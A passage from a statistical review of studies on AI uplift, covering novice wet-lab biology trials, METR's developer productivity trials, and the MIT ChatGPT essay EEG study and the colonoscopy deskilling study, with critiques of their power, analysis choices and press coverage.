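The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell culture task. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. If the true benefit were as large as the trial observed, a trial this size would have had only about an even chance of finding it statistically significant.

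Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and P fell to 0.025. But this comparison excludes people based on what they did after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be comparable. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction would have required P below 0.0125.

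### How the trial lost its power

The 153-person trial recorded nine successes. The strength of evidence about a yes-or-no outcome depends on the number of successes, so the trial is less informative than its size suggests when compared with Anthropic's groups of ten.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial properly. They used a one-sided test and aimed for 90% power. In the usual formula, 1.645 then replaces 1.96 and 1.28 replaces 0.84:

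n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × [0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596] / 0.216² ≈ 72 per arm.

That is close to the 75 they aimed for. The arithmetic was fine, but the success rates they put into it were not.

The team had expected more than half of the controls to complete the cloning task, but only 18% did. Results for virus production were even worse. The main outcome required success at all three core tasks, so the hardest task limited the overall success rate however well people did at the others. The team had also expected AI to help most with cloning, but it was the only task on which the AI arm did worse than the controls. The models often gave people incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

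The team calculated that, at the control group's observed success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds ratio is the odds of success (successes per failure) in the AI group divided by the odds in the control group. Ratios of 2 and 3 would raise the success rate to about 12% and 17%. The team's power figures look too high, since a rough recalculation with Fisher's exact test, which the team used for its main result, gives about 24% and 59%. Because five people in the control group succeeded, at least 13 in the AI group had to succeed for the difference to be significant, a risk ratio of about 2.6.

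To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 350 people per arm.

Other forecasters were optimistic too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn, but 17 virologists is a small sample.

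### What changed before anyone knew the results

The team changed several rules during the study. Only changes made after unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which arm, could have favored one side.

| Change | When |
|---|---|
| Easier standard for moving on from the first task | Day 2 |
| Less DNA required in the cloning task | During the study, before anyone submitted a sample |
| Required virus yield cut to a fifth | After the study, before unblinding |
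| Fisher's exact test in place of the registered z-test | Before unblinding |
| Pooled analysis of all five tasks | Afterwards |

The lower target for virus yield deserves the most scrutiny, because it redefined success on a core task after all the work was done. Hong and colleagues explain that they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original target, and that they matched the new one to what their own staff could achieve. Nobody analyzing the data knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have picked a target to suit either arm. The change did affect how many people counted as successful, so it would be useful to check the main result under the original target.

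The registered z-test relies on an approximation that works badly when successes are rare, so replacing it was sensible for the main outcome. But for cell culture, where successes were plentiful, the z-test would have given a P value of about 0.04 instead of 0.059. The team gave up a statistically significant result in favor of AI by keeping to the plan it had fixed before unblinding, which is good evidence of honest analysis.

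### The pooled estimate of 1.42

After finding that few people had finished, the team fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model estimates a general skill level for each person, and a difficulty and an AI effect for each task. It assumes that the five effects are similar, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the other tasks.

The model's estimated risk ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The better-known figure of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) is a prediction for a "typical" task of this kind that nobody in the trial attempted. Under the model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps on such a task. The main result has the same upper limit of 2.62 by coincidence.

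Pooling is a reasonable way to use data that a pass-or-fail test mostly discards, and three other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Hong and colleagues label the analysis as post hoc. But more than three-quarters of the 279 task successes came from the two easiest tasks, measuring liquids and growing cells. The estimate for the hard tasks therefore relies on data from the easy ones, and five tasks are too few to estimate reliably how much AI's effect varies between tasks.

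The limit of 2.62 also applies only to a single task. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. So 2.62 is not an upper limit on how much AI could have raised the chance of making a virus.

Another analysis divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI arm. This is much weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 separate contests, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step. The analysis estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The trial supports a modest benefit in getting started and making progress, most clearly in cell culture. It is unknown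 whether that benefit would have led to more completed tasks with another two months.

### Large gains on a computer

In the same month, Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology problems. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, a risk ratio of about 3.4. The paper reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

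The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and film alternated between questions with AI and questions without it, in a fixed order. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background and programming experience, worked either only with AI or only without it, usually on a single long coding or design task.

The ten gave nearly 400 answers between them, so most of the data come from very few people. Zhang and colleagues describe models that account for repeated answers from the same person and to the same question, but those models are for traits of the written responses, such as length and expressed confidence. For the 4.16, they say only that they adjusted for variability. If the calculation ignored repeated answers, the interval is too narrow. It would have to be about three times as wide on a logarithmic scale to include no effect, so the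 direction of the result is fairly safe, but its size is less certain.

Motivation could explain part of the difference. The ten were paid by the hour with no reward for correct answers, and they knew when they were working without AI. They might have given up early on hard virology questions when they had only a search engine.

The 47 others add less evidence than a sample of 47 would suggest, because only about 15 people did each of their four tasks. With seven or eight people per condition, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.4 standard deviations. On one task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. On another, everyone in both conditions scored zero. On a long virology design task, the controls scored slightly higher than the AI group, 0.58 to 0.53. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the searching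 that AI would have made easier.

### Los Alamos and the UK institute

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, ran a smaller laboratory study. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to engineer bacteria to produce insulin, some with an OpenAI reasoning model and the others with only the internet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the ten were split evenly, it would have been significant only if at least four more people had succeeded in one group than in the other.

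The laboratory's summary nevertheless states that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Watching a few people work with a chatbot can show how it might help, but not that it did. The pilot was more useful as preparation for larger studies, because the team also recorded how participants dealt with the equipment and each other, and drew lessons for study design.

The most worrying laboratory findings come from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write workable instructions for recreating a virus. The institute tested this in a real laboratory. It also said that novices given AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

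The first finding belongs with the planning trials because it is about writing instructions, even though a laboratory helped check them. The second is an existence claim. That isn't enough to establish uplift, because five novices in Hong and colleagues' control group completed the whole core sequence with only the internet.

AISI also commissioned a randomized trial about as large as Hong's, but on hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes 157 participants who attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

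### Do the trials contradict each other?

Participants in both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in roughly the same period, so better models don't explain the gap between the risk ratios of 3.4 and 0.79.

Chance isn't a very good explanation either. At a starting accuracy of 5%, Zhang's interval corresponds to risk ratios between about 2.4 and 5.3. The credible interval for Hong's pooled estimate for a typical task ends at 2.62. The two intervals barely overlap, even though Hong's estimate is the more favorable reading of the laboratory data.

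The most likely explanation is that the work was different. A test only requires the right answer, which the model can supply. In a laboratory, the user has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognize bad advice and then carry out the right step by hand. Two in five people in Hong's AI arm never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by copying than by reading. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

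Written plans fall somewhere between the two. Their results ranged from no benefit in RAND's experiment to a large benefit in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4. These results don't conflict with the laboratory trial, because someone who writes a higher-scoring plan can still fail to carry it out.

The trial conflicts with some conclusions people drew from the earlier studies. The MIT classroom exercise led to a forecast that pandemic viruses would become "widely accessible" even to people with little laboratory training. Novices in the 2025 trial had better models than those students, a full laboratory and eight weeks to work, but only about one in twenty completed three simplified steps. The forecast was about future models, so it may still come true, but it passed over the difficulty of laboratory work, which was still an obstacle in 2025.

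None of these trials repeats an earlier one. Each new team changed the models, participants, tasks and scoring at once, so any of the four could usually explain why two results differ. The closest thing to a replication is that Hong's trial and two pilots, one at Los Alamos with ten people and one by Anthropic with eight, all found no significant benefit. But pilots that small would rarely have found a benefit even if there was one.

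### One result, two readings

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* correctly reported that language models "didn't significantly help" in Hong's trial, but didn't mention how little statistical power the trial had. The article also described AI companies becoming more worried about their models over the same year, and reported that most of the biosecurity experts interviewed were more concerned about skilled people than novices. Hong's trial can't address that concern because it recruited only novices.

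In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reported no significant advantage on the hardest measure and a "positive trend" in the individual steps. Both statements are accurate, but readers can easily pick out only the one they want.

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), concluded that the risk from the models of the time was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. The post also warned that a trial may understate what a model can do in the real world, because it measures the model together with its users, who may be slow to learn to use it well. It advised companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

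A result can be a good reason to lower a risk estimate without being a good reason to stop preparing. Parry and colleagues went back to their forecasters after the trial's results were in, and 65 of them answered. The results had surprised most of them, but their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

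### Models newer than mid-2025

The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and according to METR, four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, stronger models had replaced all the ones it tested, and several more generations have come out since.

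If mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, we could reasonably expect stronger models to help them at least as much, but a null result doesn't show that stronger models will also fail to help. Better models will probably make some of the mistakes seen in the trial, such as giving wrong DNA sequences, less often. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or what people could do with better tools built around them.

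Other obstacles depend less directly on the model. A person still has to keep cells free of contamination, and may not think to send the model a photograph. Models that watch through a camera could change that, but this trial can't show by how much.

The forecasters expected slow improvement. Their median prediction for the AI arm in a repeat of the trial with newer models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues noted that AI had been outpacing forecasts on written tests. The forecasters had also just overestimated the AI arm's result, predicting 27% when it was 5%, and may have overcorrected.

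The control group's result may stay useful longer than the rest of the trial, because new AI models don't change it. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how many beginners could do this work with only the internet. In the trial, about 7% of them completed the core sequence, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 14%. A later trial can use this rate to choose a realistic sample size, or to pick tasks that more people finish. It would still need its own controls, because a different group of novices in a different laboratory might do better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

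## METR's trial of AI coding tools with 16 developers

How much AI helps programmers matters for risk because AI systems are software. If AI greatly speeds up the people who build it, better models will arrive sooner and speed up the work again, leaving less time to prepare for what they can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) mentioned this feedback loop when they recruited programmers for the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 experienced developers in the trial took 19% longer over their work when they could use AI. Skeptics cited the result as a sign that AI was less useful than its makers promised, which made it reassuring to people worried about runaway progress.

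### A coin flip for every task

METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, ran the trial between February and June 2025. The developers all contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their project for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

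The developers timed themselves and knew when they could use AI, so their records could be biased. But screen recordings showed a slowdown of 25%, close to the 24% calculated from the developers' own times on the same tasks. Reviewers also found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks on which METR had forbidden it, which is too few to matter much.

| Source | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
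|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers predicted that tasks would take an average of about 85 minutes with AI and 112 minutes without it, a reduction of 24%.

Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer in the raw data, compared with 19% longer in the adjusted estimate. By chance, these tasks were harder. Developers had predicted that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for these predictions, which is fair because the developers made them before the tasks were randomly assigned. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, so the difference in difficulty accounts for most of the drop from 34% to 19%.

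The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.079 on a logarithmic scale. With that precision, the trial had roughly a 93% chance of detecting the benefit the developers expected, so it was large enough to test their forecast. It was less suited to measuring a small slowdown, because only a slowdown of about 17% or more could have been statistically significant. The trial found a slowdown of 19%. If the true slowdown for these developers was 5%, any significant slowdown would have overstated it more than threefold.

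The trial gives stronger evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed them down. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, tasks took 2% longer with AI, which is 22 percentage points away from the 20% saving developers thought they had made. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take did track the actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. But they were too optimistic overall, and weeks of using the tools barely changed their estimates.

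### Many tasks from few people

METR's interval, 37 percentage points wide, is reasonably narrow for a trial of 16 people. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company experiments with a total of 4,867 developers and found that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points. Its interval is therefore about 6% to 46%, slightly wider than METR's.

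METR got its precision by having every developer work both ways. Suppose it had instead given eight developers AI for all their tasks and the other eight none. The 16 developers completed an average of 15.4 tasks each. If the correlation between tasks by the same person were 0.2, the effective sample size would be

246 / (1 + 14.4 × 0.2) ≈ 63.

The standard error would nearly double, and the interval around the same estimate would run from −12% to +62%. Extra tasks would help little, because data from 16 people could never provide more information than 16 / 0.2 = 80 independent tasks. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and it may have been lower in this trial, since Becker and colleagues found that knowing who did a task added little once they knew its predicted length.

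METR's design cancels out differences in developers' general speed, but not differences in how much AI helps each of them. The trial has only 16 observations of how much AI helps a developer, and they are based on unequal numbers of tasks, ranging from two to 28 per developer.

By the trial's estimates, 12 of the 16 developers (75%) were slower with AI. If AI were equally likely to help or hinder each developer, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 8% of the time. If the 16 were a random sample of similar developers, the 95% confidence interval for the share slowed by AI would be 48% to 93%.

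METR found the developers through professional contacts, online communities and lists of active contributors, and chose those with long experience of their projects, so they were not a random sample. Becker and colleagues treat the tasks as independent in their main interval, and explain that grouping tasks by developer is appropriate if the developers are treated as a random sample. Grouping them gave similar intervals, but resampling developers and then their tasks gave somewhat wider ones. The main interval would need to be only about an eighth wider, on the logarithmic scale, to include an effect of zero.

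Estimates for subgroups of the 16 developers are even less reliable. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might reverse the slowdown. After publication, a second developer realized that they had had over 100 hours of experience. Including that developer's tasks reduced the estimated speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

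### From these developers to developers in general

A repeat of the trial with different people, projects and tools could have a different true effect. The published interval doesn't allow for this. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect across such studies, on the logarithmic scale. For a claim about developers in general, the standard error is then

√(0.079² + τ²).

If τ is 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.31 and the interval widens to between −35% and +119%. Adding tasks to the original trial would reduce only the trial's own standard error of 0.079, which contributes little to the total.

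A single trial can't show how large τ is, so a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data used typical values from collections of medical and economic trials, about 0.2 and 0.3, and allowed for uncertainty about them. With the prior based on economic trials, the 95% credible interval for the average effect was −55% to +193%. The probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the prior.

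The width of that range comes almost entirely from the borrowed trials, and nobody knows whether the effects of coding tools vary as much as those of medicines or economic programs. But applying the 19% to every programmer assumes no variation at all, which is much harder to defend. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that developers' deep knowledge of their projects contributed to the slowdown, and someone starting a small new program doesn't have that advantage over the AI.

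It is just as uncertain whether the trial's results apply to AI research. Only two of the projects METR named, GPT-NeoX and Transformers, exist mainly for training or running large AI models, and they supplied 12 of the 246 tasks.

### What the authors did not claim

Becker and colleagues included a table of conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. The study doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or people in other fields. It also doesn't rule out that better models, better ways of using the existing ones or more practice would speed up these same developers.

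Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) kept to the evidence by including "some" in its headline and specifying in its first sentence that the developers were working on code they knew well. The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) called the trial "genuinely astonishing" and used it in an argument that the whole US economy depended on productivity gains that seemed "very far from materializing". The trial is weak evidence for a claim about the economy because it found a slowdown among only 16 experts working on mature projects.

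METR had expected people to overgeneralize from the trial. In an essay about how it presented the results, METR (2025) wrote that it had considered leading with the slowdown's companion finding, that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up, because this finding had stronger evidence and was more likely to hold elsewhere. It decided that doing so would underplay the slowdown, a real measurement, particularly since it was in tension with METR's own finding that AI agents could complete software tasks that take people an hour or two. So it put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, along with as many qualifications as would fit. The blog Second Thoughts still drew the lesson METR considered more robust, that people who say AI has sped up their work might be wrong.

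### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It had data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) published the estimates but said they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
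|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new estimates is statistically significant. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a time saving of about 6%, with an interval from roughly a 16% saving to a 5% slowdown. Among the original developers, the time tasks took with AI relative to without it fell by about 31% from early 2025, with an interval from 5% to 50%, if the early and late estimates are independent. This comparison is rough because six of the original developers are missing from the later group.

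The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

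Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time for half of them by 40% and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks on which AI helps, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving will be about 13%.

Selection may have affected the 2025 trial as well. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that heavy AI users might have declined to join, although nobody raised this during recruitment. One developer said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for that reason.

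Other problems arose after randomization. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR judged that the refusals and withheld tasks probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and that all the problems together made its estimate of the effect unreliable. It believed that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

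Paskov and colleagues write that, more generally, researchers struggle to define a control group and keep it free of AI once AI is part of everyday work. METR considered randomizing developers instead of tasks, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks. But even more developers might then refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. METR also considered running shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone fixed tasks.

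Readers have misreported the follow-up in both directions. METR reported "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, states that the original developers' result was "essentially unchanged", apparently mistaking −18% for another slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented an 18% productivity boost as an established finding.

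The data can still be useful for estimating speedups on particular kinds of tasks or for individual developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, and a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most. The tasks that developers withheld are probably more like the tasks with a large predicted benefit than like the average task, but no reanalysis can determine how long they would have taken.

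### Larger studies, different measures

Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem of a reluctant control group by observing developers at work instead of assigning them to conditions. Both found large gains, but neither measured how long a given task takes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer nearly doubled after ten months. The rise was gradual, starting at about 12% when a developer first used AI. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting up their work. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

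Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as review.

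| Study | Developers | Measure | Result with AI | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 | Time per task, chosen in advance | 19% more time | Yes, by task |
| He and colleagues | 802 | Pull requests per developer | About double | No |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 | Commits | 180% more | No |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 | Releases | 30% more | No |

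These results don't refute METR's 2025 trial, because the tools were newer and someone can produce more code without finishing any particular task faster. People who choose to adopt AI may also differ from those who don't. A large sample can't fix that, though both teams compared changes over time to reduce the problem. Still, the gains are large enough to make the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now. For forecasts of AI progress, even releases are only a proxy for what matters, which is how much sooner researchers get useful results.

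### Asking people how much AI helps

Researchers are more tempted to use surveys as experiments get harder to run. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, perhaps so much that they now underestimate the gains.

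AI companies also use staff surveys to judge how much their models speed up research. According to METR, the surveys in Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. A larger survey would reduce the effect of chance on the average answer but wouldn't correct a shared overestimate. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work.

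In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. METR knew of no other study that had compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. Because the figure comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools, it may be far too large or too small to correct self-reports from AI researchers working with today's models.

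## The essay-writing brain study and the study of 19 endoscopists

METR's trial measured how AI affects people's work while they are using it. Another worry is that people who get used to AI become worse at working without it, which would leave them less able to catch its mistakes or cope when it fails. Two studies from 2025 helped spread that worry. In one, researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. In the other, 19 doctors in Poland found growths in a smaller share of their unassisted colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI. Neither study could show that using AI had caused anyone to lose an ability.

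### Three sessions and a swap

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided their 54 participants into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each participant did three sessions in their assigned group while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In a fourth session, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools, and people from the no-tools group used ChatGPT.

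The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a statistical measure of how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as "under-engagement". They called the overall pattern "cognitive debt".

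The first three sessions can only show what happens while people are using ChatGPT. The idea of a debt that people carry into later work depends on the fourth session, which only 18 people completed.

Those 18 came from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups, so half of the 36 people who could have switched did so. If they split evenly, each group had nine members, and the minimum detectable effect rose from about 0.9 standard deviations to 1.3. Dropout can also bias the comparison. For example, if the no-tools participants who came back were the ones who enjoyed writing, while the ChatGPT users who came back were just the ones with free time, the two groups would differ in motivation before the session began.

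Full turnout wouldn't have fixed the design. The ChatGPT group never wrote unaided at the start, so there is no baseline against which to measure a decline. The no-tools group is a poor substitute because its members had already practiced writing unaided three times with the EEG running, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study. Their lower connectivity might reflect a lack of practice rather than harm from the chatbot.

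In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem. Participants in the fourth session wrote on topics they had already seen, but there was no comparison group that wrote on a familiar topic with the same tool as before. Without one, we can't tell how much of the change came from familiarity alone.

They also found a contradiction in the fourth session's results on quoting. In the results section, people who had switched from ChatGPT to no tools quoted their essays more accurately than people who had switched the other way. The discussion and abstract give the opposite result. If the results section is correct, the behavioral evidence counts against a lasting effect.

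### Nearly a thousand pairs of electrodes

The EEG headset recorded from 32 places on the scalp. The analysis distinguishes the influence of A on B from that of B on A, so there were 32 × 31 = 992 connections to compare, and the team looked at several frequency bands. As far as Stanković and colleagues could tell, the team ran a separate analysis of variance (a test of whether averages differ between groups or sessions) for each pair, up to a limit of 1,000. It then ran further tests between particular groups and sessions.

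Without correction, 992 tests of effects that don't exist would give about 50 false positives. Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for this by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. But they wrote only that they did so "when multiple comparisons were involved", and didn't report what share they would accept. The EEG differences may well be real, but readers can't tell how many survive a proper correction.

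Stanković and colleagues calculated that the essay-writing study needed about 159 participants to have 95% power to detect a medium-sized difference among three groups. The usual 80% power would require about 100. The study had 54, which gives it roughly 50% power, low enough that the statistically significant differences it found probably overstate the true ones.

The results are also less consistent than the abstract implies. The paper counts the connections that are significantly stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't measure the total strength of anyone's brain activity. The ChatGPT group had more of these stronger connections than the no-tools group in the beta band, and more than the search group in some bands.

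Even a solid difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret, because weaker connectivity can reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. The groups were also doing different things, since pasting in a paragraph doesn't involve composing it. Kosmyna told WBUR (2025) that the results meant only that less data was flowing between parts of the brain, not that participants were stupid or had brain damage.

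Two English teachers and an AI judge scored the essays. An AI judge may favor text from a similar model, so its scores can't replace the teachers'. Kosmyna described the ChatGPT group's essays as very homogeneous, but that mostly reflects the chatbot's prose rather than the users' ability. Some of the paper's comparisons by essay topic used only two to four essays per group. Stanković and colleagues saw no strong evidence that using ChatGPT worsened performance, and recommended a more systematic comparison of essay quality.

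The quoting result from the earlier sessions is easier to believe. The ChatGPT group quoted its essays significantly less accurately than either other group. The search group did as well as the no-tools group (p = 1), which doesn't fit the theory that cognitive debt grows with each step toward relying on tools. A simpler explanation is that people remember sentences they wrote themselves. Participants also said they were short of time, which may have encouraged copying.

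The study therefore supports the modest claim that people who have ChatGPT help with a timed essay remember less of its wording and feel less like its author. This matters to a teacher who sets essays so that students learn from writing them, but it isn't evidence that the students have become less able to write.

Neither a reply to the comment nor a direct replication appears to have been published. *PAUSE* (September 2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, still cites the study as a preprint, a paper released before peer review. It also describes a much larger analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on problems that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions. These results are more relevant to learning than an EEG recording, although a comparison over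 time can't rule out that other changes in those years caused them.

### The words the team asked reporters to avoid

Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) published an FAQ asking people, especially journalists, not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage" when discussing the study. They later added "brain scans" and "terrifying findings".

The list had limited effect. On June 24, 2025, two weeks after the preprint came out, TechNewsWorld ran the headline *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time*. "Harm" was on the list, and the team had measured brain activity, essays and recall, not critical thinking. In TIME, Chow wrote that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay", though the article mentioned the small sample and the lack of peer review. The most careful of these stories was Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*,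 which put scientists' warnings about overreading a small experiment directly under the headline.

Reporters were only partly to blame. According to the abstract, ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months, a claim that is hard to paraphrase without a word like "harm". Kosmyna also told TIME that bringing ChatGPT into kindergartens would be "absolutely bad and detrimental" because developing brains were at the highest risk, though the study's participants were 18 to 39 years old. The MIT Media Lab then published its own roundup of the publicity, *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*.

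Prominent policy documents don't seem to cite the study, but researchers do, and not always accurately. *Prober.ai* (2026), a paper about a writing tutor, says the study found that the effect persisted even when participants were instructed to treat the AI as a "thinking partner", but the study's protocol contains no such instruction.

### Before and after AI in four Polish clinics

The colonoscopy study has a stronger outcome measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

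Four Polish centres had joined a randomized trial of software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. From late 2021 the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures from the days without AI with procedures from the three months before the centres introduced it. The study left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

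| Centre | Adenomas found before AI | Adenomas found afterwards, without AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

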